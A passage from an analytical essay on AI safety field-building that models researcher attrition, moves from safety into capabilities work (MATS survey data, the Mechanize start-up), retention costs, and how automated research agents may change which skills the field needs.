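Funders can reduce the harm without promising permanent funding by giving notice of cuts, which the Future Fund's grantees did not get. In the savings example above, a researcher with three months of savings has a 36% chance of being lost to the field after a sudden cut. With six months' notice, the chance falls to 19% if the researcher starts a job search immediately. When jobs are scarce, the same notice lowers it from 43% to 32%.

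## Moves from safety work into capabilities work

When a safety researcher burns out and becomes a schoolteacher, the field loses only the research they would have done. A researcher who moves into capabilities work may also add to the danger. Suppose a year of safety research is worth 1, and a year of that person's capabilities work does harm k in the same unit. The loss per year is then 1 if they become a teacher and 1 + k if they move into capabilities work. If k is above 1, the capabilities work does more harm than their safety research would have done good.

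Training programmes can add to this harm because much of what they teach is useful for both safety and capabilities work. When MATS asked alumni in 2024 how the programme had helped them through job interviews, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills. Someone who learns to run experiments on language models for a safety paper can run similar ones for a product team.

### How many people move

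The 2024 MATS survey, as corrected, found one person out of 72 (1.4%) in capabilities work. This excludes two people in capabilities work who answered late. MATS had first reported 7%, which counted those two and another two who had not finished the programme by the survey's cut-off date. Including only the late answers gives three out of 74 (4.1%). With so few people, chance alone means the true share could be as high as about 7.5% without the late answers or 11% with them. Alumni who had moved into capabilities work may also have been less willing to reply.

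Clay roughly estimated from the LinkedIn profiles of 647 fellowship alumni that 4.5% (about 30 people) worked at frontier AI companies outside explicit safety teams. That group could include lawyers, recruiters and policy staff, who don't build models, and it leaves out anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company. Job titles are also a poor guide to what people do. For example, one MATS alumnus was about to join an Anthropic safety team as a "Member of Technical Staff", a title that doesn't identify the team.

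The highest estimate of the share of alumni in capabilities work comes from MATS itself. In the discussion below *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a commenter from MATS wrote that its career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. If about 80% of alumni are in safety, about 10% are in capabilities, seven times the corrected survey figure. Some alumni may have moved since 2024, and MATS may have used a broader definition of capabilities work, but a gap like this would also appear if people in capabilities jobs tend not to answer surveys about AI safety.

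### Why the label is hard to apply

The 4.1% depends heavily on how alumni labelled their work. All three people behind it ticked the capabilities box, but only one was clearly doing capabilities work. That person was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which puts models through the first and largest stage of their training. Another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety. MATS said that alumni on safety teams at AI companies generally chose the alignment category, but that some chose both.

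Ryan Kidd, who leads MATS, said that "all safety work is capabilities work" in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Researchers concerned with safety developed it to steer models towards what users want. It also turned systems that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions, which helped to make ChatGPT a success and drew money and talent into the industry. Kidd compared this to passengers who, once they trust an aeroplane to land where they want to go, also want it to fly faster.

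Whether the inventors of this technique did capabilities work depends on what would have happened without them. Kidd thought someone else would soon have had the idea and was evenly split on whether the work had sped up capabilities unnecessarily. Kidd also pointed out that safety research benefited, because some of it was impossible until models became more capable.

Interpretability has a similar problem. Learning how a model keeps track of a long argument may help researchers detect deception, but engineers could use the same finding to build a model that reasons better. Work on automating safety research is even harder to classify, because a system that can design and run safety experiments can probably do the same for capabilities. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, found this uncomfortably close to self-improving AI.

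Some safety staff do work that helps a product ship. Suppose a team cuts the rate at which a model gives dangerous advice from one answer in a thousand to one in a million. The model is safer, but the company can now also sell it to hospitals and banks, and may spend the revenue on training a larger one. Kidd argued that reducing the cost of making systems safe is valuable because companies will then do it. By the definition used here, the team does capabilities work only if the extra revenue and trust matter more than the accidents it prevents, and people outside the company are unlikely to know whether this is so.

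A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* worried that much current safety research makes today's models behave well without solving the problem for far more capable ones. On this view, some people whom MATS counts as successes belong with the capabilities researchers. MATS's ratio is eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities. If two of those eight were counted as capabilities researchers instead, the ratio would fall to 2:1.

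### Mechanize

In the best-documented recent case, three researchers from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, announced a start-up called Mechanize in April 2025. Fortune reported that Matthew Barnett had already left Epoch, while Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil would stay for about another month. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI agents practise office tasks, along with tests of how well they do. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, the company's first target was software development.

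Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) explained their reasons for founding the company in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*. They called the potential market "absurdly large", noting that American workers earn about $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide about $60 trillion. They also expected complete automation to bring explosive growth, much higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine, and wanted this to happen as soon as possible. People who fear advanced AI generally think such speed is the danger. An outsider can't tell how much the founders were motivated by the commercial opportunity and how much by their different belief about what is good for the world.

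Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic, also quoted by Fortune, saw the announcement as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding into capabilities work all along. These complaints are in tension, because the founders did not switch sides if their work was already helping AI companies. If it was safety work, the field lost three experienced people who may now be its opponents. It is hard to say which description fits better, because measuring how fast AI is improving can help governments prepare and companies plan.

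Mechanize adds only three people to the total, but a company can hire many more, including people who never had any connection with AI safety. A survey that weighted each alumnus equally would not capture this effect.

### What draws people across

Pay is the most obvious attraction. Kidd estimated in the interview that a junior software engineer joining a frontier company might earn around $350,000 a year, and guessed that many mid-level staff earn over $1 million, but had no private data. Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, had collected salaries from the American tax filings of AI safety and effective altruism non-profits, where the most common pay in 2023 was about $178,000. Typical pay at these non-profits is probably lower, because the filings list senior staff and the highest earners and omit many people earning under $100,000. MATS paid its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month,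 equivalent to $60,000 a year, plus housing and meals.

However, these pay gaps are between types of employer. Kidd said that frontier companies pay safety staff as much as anyone else, so a researcher who only wants more money can leave a non-profit for a company's safety team. Pay can still lead to capabilities work in two steps. The researcher joins the company for the salary, then a year later moves to a neighbouring capabilities team that has a more interesting problem or needs help before a release. The second move brings no pay rise and perhaps no new job title, so outsiders may never notice it.

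Money also matters less to some people than these figures suggest. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. But the programme lasts only a few months, and it is much easier to go without pay for that long than for a career.

Companies can also offer computing power and access to their newest models. MATS gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, which is enough for many experiments on smaller models but far too little to train a leading one. How much this matters depends on the research. Kidd thought interpretability researchers could do excellent work on openly available models, while people studying how weaker systems can supervise stronger ones would need models nearer the frontier. The second group therefore has more reason to join a company. One alumnus who was pausing a PhD to join Anthropic's safety staff cited engineering experience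 at a leading company, career capital and savings, as well as the chance to do useful alignment work.

Others may move because they can't find a safety job. Kidd wrote that the best option for many rejected applicants seems to be building their skills through a PhD in computer science or a job at an ordinary technology company. Either is a sensible way to prepare for another application, but also makes it easier to enter capabilities work. A programme that trains more people than the field can hire could therefore add to the capabilities workforce even if every graduate wanted to work on safety.

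People can also move because their beliefs about risk change. Kidd said that language models had turned out to understand human values better than many early theorists expected. Someone who goes further and concludes that the danger was exaggerated has little reason to avoid capabilities work. Someone who thinks powerful AI will arrive at about the same time whatever they do may also decide that taking a capabilities job does no harm. There are no figures for how many people move for these reasons. Labenz was surprised by how little people's estimates of the risk had changed, which is weak evidence that such changes of mind are uncommon.

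### The ratio argument

Defenders of training programmes respond that safety gains more from each new person because the field is so much smaller than capabilities. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of the graduates went into capabilities. The commenter considered it very pessimistic to assume that half would do so.

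The arithmetic is right, but improving the ratio is a lenient standard. If the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers starts at 10:1, a programme improves it as long as fewer than ten of its graduates enter capabilities for each one who enters safety. A programme that sent 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety would meet that standard, but hardly anyone would want to fund it.

Whether the ratio is the right measure depends on how safety work reduces risk. Suppose 10,000 capabilities researchers would take twelve years to build dangerous AI, and that progress speeds up in proportion to their number. The table shows how much research safety researchers could finish before dangerous AI arrives.

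| People added | Capabilities to safety | Years until dangerous AI | Years of safety research completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0:1 | 12.0 | 12,000 |
| 500 to safety only | 6.7:1 | 12.0 | 18,000 |
| 500 to each | 7.0:1 | 11.4 | 17,100 |
| 100 to safety, 900 to capabilities | 9.9:1 | 11.0 | 12,100 |

If only the total amount of safety research matters, the argument succeeds. Adding 500 people to each side raises the total by 43%, because 1,500 people working for 11.4 years do more than 1,000 people working for 12. The last programme also raises it by about 1%.

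But some preparations depend more on time than on people. A government that needs eleven and a half years to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections would finish with six months to spare if nobody ran the programme. If the programme added 500 people each to safety and capabilities work, the government would miss the deadline by nearly four weeks, and the extra safety researchers would help only if they could speed up the negotiations. The same is true of research in which each experiment has to wait for the result of the last. If the outcome depends mainly on such slow processes, losing seven months matters more than improving the ratio.

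Diminishing returns weaken the argument further. Suppose that doubling the number of safety researchers raises their yearly output by only 23%, the figure Cook and Corlouer assumed for doubling research spending. Adding 500 people each to safety and capabilities then increases the total output of safety research by 8% instead of 43%. The programme that sends 900 people into capabilities reduces that output by about 6%, although it still improves the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers.

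The table's estimate of the lost time may be too high, because AI progress also depends on computing power, and 5% more researchers probably don't speed it up by 5%. The estimate may also be too low, because graduates of a selective programme could be much better than the average capabilities researcher.

The result also depends on the invented starting point. *Building the field of AI safety* puts the number of people working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Kidd gives a range of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff. With 3,000 safety researchers, adding 500 people to each side would only improve the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 3.3:1 to 3.0:1. The argument gets weaker as the safety field grows and becomes less neglected.

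### Influence from inside a company

Some people reply that a safety-minded employee does good even in a capabilities job, because they might notice a warning sign that others would ignore, or object to a rushed release. In a 2023 answer to critics of rapid growth, MATS argued that placing competent safety researchers at new AI organisations early was important. Kidd has also argued for having a company near the frontier that accepts slightly worse performance in exchange for safety, because governments could then point to its product as proof that competitors can do the same.

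The evidence that safety-minded staff can change what AI companies do is mostly anecdotal. The public resignations of 2026 show that insiders can draw attention to a danger, though a person who resigns in protest has probably lost hope of changing the company from within. With feedback training, safety-minded staff changed how the whole industry builds its models, making them easier to steer and much easier to sell. Nobody seems to have compared the decisions of companies or teams with many safety-minded people to those of similar ones with few.

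Influence also depends on the job. The head of a safety team may have a say in whether a model is ready for release, but one engineer among more than 5,000 employees usually won't. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* suggested that knowing about safety could make such an engineer quicker to change course if the evidence of danger grew. That knowledge could also help the engineer turn safety findings into better products. And employees who own shares in their company have a financial reason to believe its next model is safe. The reply is therefore more convincing for people who join a company to work on safety than for those who have switched to capabilities work.

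### When a programme does net harm

Suppose that, of the graduates who go into either kind of work, a share q end up in capabilities and the rest in safety. If each safety researcher does 1 unit of good and each switcher does k units of harm, after subtracting any good they do from inside, the programme does net harm when

qk > 1 − q, or k > (1 − q) / q.

The right-hand side is the number of graduates working in safety for each one working in capabilities. At MATS's ratio of 8:1, a switcher would have to do enough harm to outweigh the good that eight safety researchers do.

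| Source of the count | Safety to capabilities | Harm per switcher needed for net harm |
|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024, as corrected | 56:1 | more than 56 |
| The same, with the two late answers | 19:1 | more than 19 |
| Clay's estimate | 18:1 | more than 18 |
| MATS career data, 2026 | 8:1 | more than 8 |
| The same, with two in eight reclassified | 2:1 | more than 2 |

Published guesses at k are far below these thresholds. In 2023, MATS wrote that one additional safety researcher would offset five to ten additional capabilities researchers, because there was more easy progress left to make in safety and most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation. That puts k between 0.1 and 0.2. The commenter from MATS who gave the 8:1 ratio later put the number offset at about 100, though they said 10 "isn't crazy", which puts k between 0.01 and 0.1. Both guesses come from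 MATS, which has an interest in the answer.

The assumptions behind the ratio argument give a similar number. If progress is proportional to headcount and only the total amount of safety research matters, one more capabilities researcher cancels a fraction S/C of one safety researcher's work, where S and C are the numbers of safety and capabilities researchers. With 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, k is 0.1. With 3,000 safety researchers it is 0.3, because each lost month removes three times as much safety research. For k to reach 8, a switcher would have to speed up AI as much as 80 average capabilities researchers in the first case and 27 in the second.

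A programme is responsible only for what it changes, so the condition also needs two more terms. Let v be the share of safety researchers who would not have worked on safety without the programme, and u the share of switchers who would not have worked on capabilities. The programme then does net harm when

quk > (1 − q)v.

MATS argued that u is small, since its typical fellow in 2023 was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics and would probably have worked in AI anyway. It also tried to deter people who only wanted an AI career by paying less than an industry internship and asking applicants detailed questions about safety. But v may also be small, because the programme selects people who are already interested in safety. At 8:1, if all the switchers but only a quarter of the safety researchers owe their careers to the programme, the threshold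 for k falls from 8 to 2. If those shares are reversed, it rises to 32.

Averages can also hide a few people who matter far more than the rest. Suppose 900 graduates split in MATS's ratio, with 800 working in safety and 100 switching to capabilities. If 99 of the switchers each do 0.1 units of harm and the last founds a company that does 1,000, the total harm is about 1,010 and the programme is harmful overall. A survey that found three of the switchers would have a 97% chance of missing the founder.

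This possibility explains much of the disagreement over past programmes. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argued that efforts to build a movement around extinction risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that anyone who counts those companies should probably judge the efforts strongly harmful so far. The post's author replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it for the wider effort to prevent catastrophes, and that without this effort the world would face the same technology but understand it less. A few people can also produce large benefits. Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, after a MATS fellowship, and a respondent to the 2024 survey said that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

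The post also predicted that programmes would speed up AI much less in future than in the past, because so many people with no interest in safety now invest in AI. This is plausible for most people who switch to capabilities work, since a large company could easily replace them. It is less reassuring about founders, because Mechanize's three founders started it in 2025, when AI companies already had plenty of money.

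## What turnover does to the returns on early recruitment

A funder who pays to train a researcher spends the money at once and gets the research year by year. It stops when the researcher leaves or when the horizon ends. The horizon, T, is the number of years in which human safety research can still affect the outcome. If the leaving rate h is constant, a recruit's expected working years are the area under the survival curve up to the horizon:

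W = ∫ e^(−ht) dt = (1 − e^(−hT)) / h, with t running from 0 to T.

Over a very long horizon, W approaches 1/h, or about 19 years at an annual leaving rate of 5.2% and 7 years at 13.9%. Both rates come from effective altruism because nobody has measured one for AI safety.

| Horizon | Nobody leaves | 5.2% leave a year | 13.9% leave a year | Years gained by the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
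| 12 years | 12.0 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 15 years | 15.0 | 10.4 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| 58 years | 58.0 | 18.2 | 7.2 | 11.0 |

The 80% interval in Ord's March 2026 forecast starts at three years, leaving roughly a 10% chance that AI able to take over the world arrives sooner. Twelve years is Ord's median, and fifteen is slightly later. The last row is the career in the Center for AI Safety's worked example, which has no horizon. The horizon could also end without a catastrophe, if AI systems become so good at safety research that human work no longer adds anything.

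Forecast timelines to AGI have shortened since the timing models appeared. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer quoted a median forecast of 2040 from the forecasting site Metaculus, which was 18 years away. Someone recruited then could expect 11.7 working years before AGI at the lower leaving rate and 6.6 at the higher. On Ord's median, someone recruited in 2026 can expect 8.9 or 5.8. The comparison is loose because the two forecasts define AGI differently. The shorter horizon removes 2.8 expected working years at the lower rate but only 0.8 at the higher, because most recruits at the higher rate would have left by then anyway.

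### Short horizons and long training

With three years left, cutting the leaving rate from 13.9% to 5.2% adds only about four months of work per recruit, while a year of training before any useful research takes away eleven months or more. Shortening training from twelve months to eight would therefore do about as much good as that cut in attrition. With fifteen years left, the same cut adds about four years of work, and the training still takes away less than one. The gain from the cut equals the loss from training when about five and a half years are left.

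Training may also get longer. Cook and Corlouer point out that as a field accumulates research, newcomers have more to read before they can contribute. A five-year doctorate that begins today would outlast a three-year horizon, so only research done as a student would count.

Lost output among people who stay also matters more, relative to departures, when time is short. Over three years, an annual leaving rate of 5.2% removes 7.4% of the work a recruit could have done. By a rough estimate, mental health problems reduce the field's output by 6% to 7%. If both figures are right, restoring everyone to full health would do almost as much good over three years as preventing every departure. Over fifteen years, departures at the same rate remove 31% of the work, while the output loss is still 6% to 7%.

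The figures for 58 years are the least reliable, because the leaving rate usually falls over time. In the earlier hypothetical group, 55 of 100 entrants left at 30% a year and the other 45 at 3%. A constant rate fitted to that group's first five years gives an average of 7.4 working years over a 58-year career, but the true average is 14.2. Over fifteen years it gives 6.4 against a true average of 7.2, and over three years its estimate is about a month too high.

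A fixed twelve-year horizon is also unrealistic, though this matters less. If the horizon instead has a constant chance of ending each year, with a median of twelve years, the expected working years become 9.1 and 5.1, close to the 8.9 and 5.8 in the table. Ord's forecast has a longer tail than this, which would favour the lower leaving rate somewhat more.

### Recruits who bring in others

Ord's case for early movement building depends on recruits recruiting others. If each member brings in b new people a year and members leave at an annual rate h, the field's size after t years is proportional to e^((b−h)t). The table assumes b is 0.25 and follows one founding member and everyone who joins through that person over the next ten years.

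| Leaving rate | People after ten years | Total years of work | People each member brings in before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 12.2 | 44.7 | No limit |
| 5.2% a year | 7.2 | 31.5 | 4.8 |
| 13.9% a year | 3.0 | 18.4 | 1.8 |

Attrition removes more work when recruitment compounds, because losing a member in year two also means losing the people they would have recruited later. Over ten years, the higher attrition rate removes 46% of the work if members recruit no one and 59% if they do.

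The last column works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, so the chain grows as long as each member brings in more than one other before leaving. If b dropped to 10% a year, members would bring in 1.9 people each at the lower leaving rate. At the higher rate they would bring in only 0.7, and the chain would die out unless people kept joining by other routes. Ord expected recruiting to slow once the people easiest to recruit had joined, so b will probably fall at some point.

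Applying these multipliers to the field's estimated growth, also 25% a year, would be a mistake because that estimate comes from headcounts, which already reflect departures. The leaving rate changes only how many recruits that growth requires.

Some recruits would have joined later anyway. A programme that persuades one of them to start two years sooner gains at most two years of their work, plus whatever those two years lead to. This gain is small, and attrition reduces it little because it covers such a short period.

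Research capacity wears out at 3% a year in Cook and Corlouer's main model, which is slower than people leave at either of these rates. At 3%, a unit of capacity created now would yield 12.1 years of use over fifteen years, against 10.4 for people at the lower leaving rate and 6.3 at the higher. But their stock of capacity also includes technical knowledge and safe models, and a good paper remains useful after its author has left. If written results never aged, an overall loss of 3% would be right if people made up 57% of the stock's value at the lower leaving rate, or 22% at the higher. Since results do age, those shares would have to be smaller. Cook and Corlouer add that outdated research may still have some value if it attracted new people to the field.

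A funder choosing between funding a fellowship and saving the money should therefore use the leaving rates for people, since a fellowship mostly trains people. The 3% rate is easier to defend for a funder who mostly pays for papers and software. Cook and Corlouer's 90% interval extends to 20%, so their model could reasonably use either leaving rate.

### What a single departure costs

If a researcher leaves with twelve years of the horizon remaining, the field loses 8.9 expected years of work at the lower leaving rate and 5.8 at the higher. Both figures are below twelve because the researcher might have left later anyway, and both assume that nobody takes over the work.

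When a researcher leaves, someone else usually fills the post. If the post stays empty for four months and the replacement works at half speed for the first year, the employer loses ten months of work instead of several years. The same is true for the field as a whole only if the replacement comes from outside it. When one safety organisation hires from another, the vacancy moves to the second organisation, and the field remains a person short until someone new enters it.

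Many people are waiting to enter the field at junior level. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that even the best candidate assessments correlate only moderately with later job performance. If selection is that noisy, the applicant just below the cut-off is probably about as good as the one just above it, and a junior researcher who leaves is fairly easy to replace.

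But the same surplus also lowers the value of recruiting. If organisations can refill a junior post within a few months, they are short of posts, not juniors, and one more recruit adds little. A funder therefore can't count each recruit as a gain of nine years of research and each departure as a loss of only ten months. Both numbers are large if people are scarce and small if posts are. This seriously weakens any defence of mass recruitment that relies on leavers being easy to replace.

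Departures also reduce output less when the people leaving were badly suited to the work. If two of ten researchers leave, and each had been producing a fifth as much as a typical colleague, headcount falls by 20% but output falls by only about 5%, and their supervisors get time back. Some early attrition substitutes for better selection, because neither the researcher nor the employer can be sure of the match until they have tried it.

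In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Some thought that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four to five times as many candidates. If short trials work, more people will leave after a month and fewer after two years. A survey that counted everyone who started a trial would then record higher attrition, even though the field would be wasting less.

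Some people who leave AI safety later return. If a researcher takes two years away to look after a child or work in government, the field loses at most those two years plus the time it takes to catch up, which may be considerable because the subject changes so fast.

### Losing a mentor

The less damaging departures described so far are mostly those of junior staff. Experienced researchers are much harder to replace, and by most accounts AI safety organisations are short of them. The people MATS Research interviewed described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so an organisation may have the money to hire beginners but too few people to supervise them. It then hires only people who need little supervision, which keeps promising beginners out.

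*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that research managers are especially hard to find, even though they needn't be great researchers. It relies partly on the MATS interviews, so the two sources are not independent. The interviews record impressions from organisations that MATS chose, few of them in governance. MATS also runs a training programme, and the findings support its importance. Still, MATS had little reason to exaggerate a shortage of mentors, since such a shortage suggests that fellowships are already producing more juniors than the field can absorb.

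Training researchers takes many mentors. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, the fellowship places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. If a mentor drops out and no other mentor can take on another fellow, about one fellow loses a place.

Suppose a mentor who was about to leave stays one more year and trains one person who would otherwise not have entered the field. With a twelve-year horizon, the newcomer has eleven years left after training and is expected to work for 8.4 of them at the lower leaving rate. The mentor's extra year then produces more than nine years of research, including the mentor's own year. At the higher leaving rate, the total is 6.6 years. With a three-year horizon, it is just under three years at either rate, because the newcomer has only two years left after training. These are upper limits, because the newcomer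 might have found another mentor or might not have stayed in the field after training.

A field can't quickly replace a lost mentor by recruiting students. If it takes six years to become a good mentor (an illustrative figure), 73% of recruits will still be in the field by then at the lower leaving rate and 44% at the higher. The field would have to recruit 1.4 or 2.3 people for each one who stays that long, and not everyone who stays will be good at supervising. Attrition among juniors in 2026 therefore leads to a shortage of mentors in 2032. If the horizon is shorter than six years, the only mentors who can help are those already in the field and experienced people who move in from elsewhere.

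Operations and grantmaking have this problem too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* calls senior operations staff critically important because an organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to expand. It estimates that a few dozen people worldwide make AI safety grants. If there are 40, each departure removes 2.5% of the field's capacity to assess applications, and delays in grantmaking can push out researchers whose money is running low. An average attrition rate gives the same weight to the loss of a grantmaker, a mentor or a first-year fellow.

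### Keeping people or recruiting more

In a field of 1,100 people, the narrow count of AI safety staff, cutting the annual leaving rate by one percentage point keeps 11 more people a year. That is few compared with the 340 to 450 recruits the field needs each year to keep growing by 25% annually, but the people kept already know how to do the work.

Suppose a new recruit does no useful research in the first year and half as much as an experienced colleague in the second. At the lower leaving rate, an experienced person will do 2.8 years of work over a three-year horizon and a new recruit 1.3, so keeping 11 experienced people adds as much work as recruiting 23 new ones. Over fifteen years, recruits have time to catch up, and keeping 11 adds as much as recruiting 13. So although attrition as a whole does less damage over a short horizon, it takes more new recruits to match the work of each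 experienced person.

Whether retention is the better buy depends on what it costs. If a measure costs s dollars a year for every person in the field and lowers the leaving rate by Δh, the cost of each person kept is

s / Δh.

A measure that cost $1,000 per employee and lowered the attrition rate by one percentage point would cost $100,000 for each person kept. If a $10,000 raise for everyone had the same effect, it would cost $1 million for each person kept, because nearly all the money would go to people who were staying anyway.

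For comparison, MATS's published stipends and computing budgets come to about $30,000 for a ten-week fellowship, and a six-month extension adds about $46,000 in stipend. If three quarters of fellows end up in the field, that is about $100,000 per entrant, excluding housing, staff, mentors' time and computing during the extension. If half of those entrants would have joined the field without the programme, the cost is about $200,000 for each person it adds.

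Supporting only the people who are about to leave for lack of money can be much cheaper than raising pay generally. In the earlier savings example, a researcher who loses a grant has three months of savings and a 10% chance of finding new funding each month. Paying them MATS's extension stipend of $7,680 a month for up to six more months while they search would cost $26,000 on average. This would cut the chance that the field loses them from 36% to 19%, so each researcher kept costs about $150,000. That cost is competitive with a fellowship, although the 10% is invented and a lower chance would raise the cost. The researcher could also do research during the paid months.

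A full comparison needs several figures that nobody has published:

- what a programme spends on each person who enters the field because of it, including the hours its mentors could have spent on research;
- how much a given retention measure lowers the leaving rate, compared with a similar group that didn't receive it;
- how long the people it keeps then stay, since a pay rise that delays a departure by one year is worth one year and not a career;
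- how productive those people are, because someone who stays only for the money, or is already exhausted, may do less than the average colleague.

Evidence on whether an intervention reduces leaving will be the hardest to get. A one-year randomised trial would need more than 13,000 people, about twelve times the narrow count of the field, to detect a fall in the annual leaving rate from 5% to 4%. Trials could detect only much bigger effects, or effects on groups with a high leaving rate, such as people whose grants have just ended. Funders will probably have to decide whether to support interventions with smaller effects without good evidence that they work.

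### Skills that AI makes obsolete

Even a researcher who never leaves may find that AI systems can do the job. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that this had largely happened for one kind of safety research. Teams of five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, flattery and a tendency to obey disguised harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvements held up on a test the agents had never seen.

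Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to devise methods for the same benchmarks in up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. At the quoted rates of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher, running five agents for 6.4 hours cost $128, while one researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200. The $128 excludes the computing used to train the models. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

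Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also had a score to improve, and many of the hardest questions in AI safety don't have one. Some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each attempt far slower. But a new fellow might have expected to spend years inventing and testing fixes for measurable faults.

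Deciding which research is worth doing seems to be harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree on 77%. Each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than chance.

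Human judgement did not do very well in the study either. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 77% after they talked through their differences and Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences with a clear gap in scores. The models had no such discussion, and one reader of *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. The test therefore shows that models are worse at recognising the clear cases, but gives little evidence about who would be right about the rest.

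In two other recent tests, models also fell short of people. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models generally found the right topics but seldom the specific approaches that people later used, and expert reviewers rated the proposals furthest behind the human work on chance of success. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own work in November, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

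The field also has a reason to keep experienced people even if models seem to match them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A developer might then trust a dangerous system. If that is right, the field will need people who can find such errors, and they will be most valuable when AI is doing most of the research.

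Employers interviewed by MATS Research expected something similar. They thought that within two to five years they would want fewer juniors for technical work and more people with strategic judgement and research taste, the ability to pick promising directions without constant guidance. They also found that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools, because juniors tended to accept bad code that someone later had to rewrite. These expectations may be no better than other forecasts, since MATS had not formally checked how well a similar 2024 report had held up when a reader asked.

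Turnover's effect on the returns to early recruitment depends on which skills a recruit brings. Suppose a recruit's skills lose 20% of their value each year, the top of Cook and Corlouer's interval for research in general. Adding that to the leaving rate cuts the recruit's expected value over fifteen years from 10.4 years of work to 3.9 at the lower leaving rate, and from 6.3 to 2.9 at the higher. Reducing attrition from the higher rate to the lower then gains about one year of work instead of four. For recruits like these, a funder should shift attention from retention to how soon they can start.

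The work of people with the judgement to direct AI agents well may become more valuable each year. If their output doubled every two years, the higher leaving rate would remove 35% of their work over five years, compared with 28% if output stayed level. Retaining them would then matter more, but recruiting them early is difficult. Students usually acquire this judgement by running many experiments under supervision, and AI agents are now taking over those experiments while supervisors remain scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* recommends aiming new programmes at more senior people, who already have some of this judgement.
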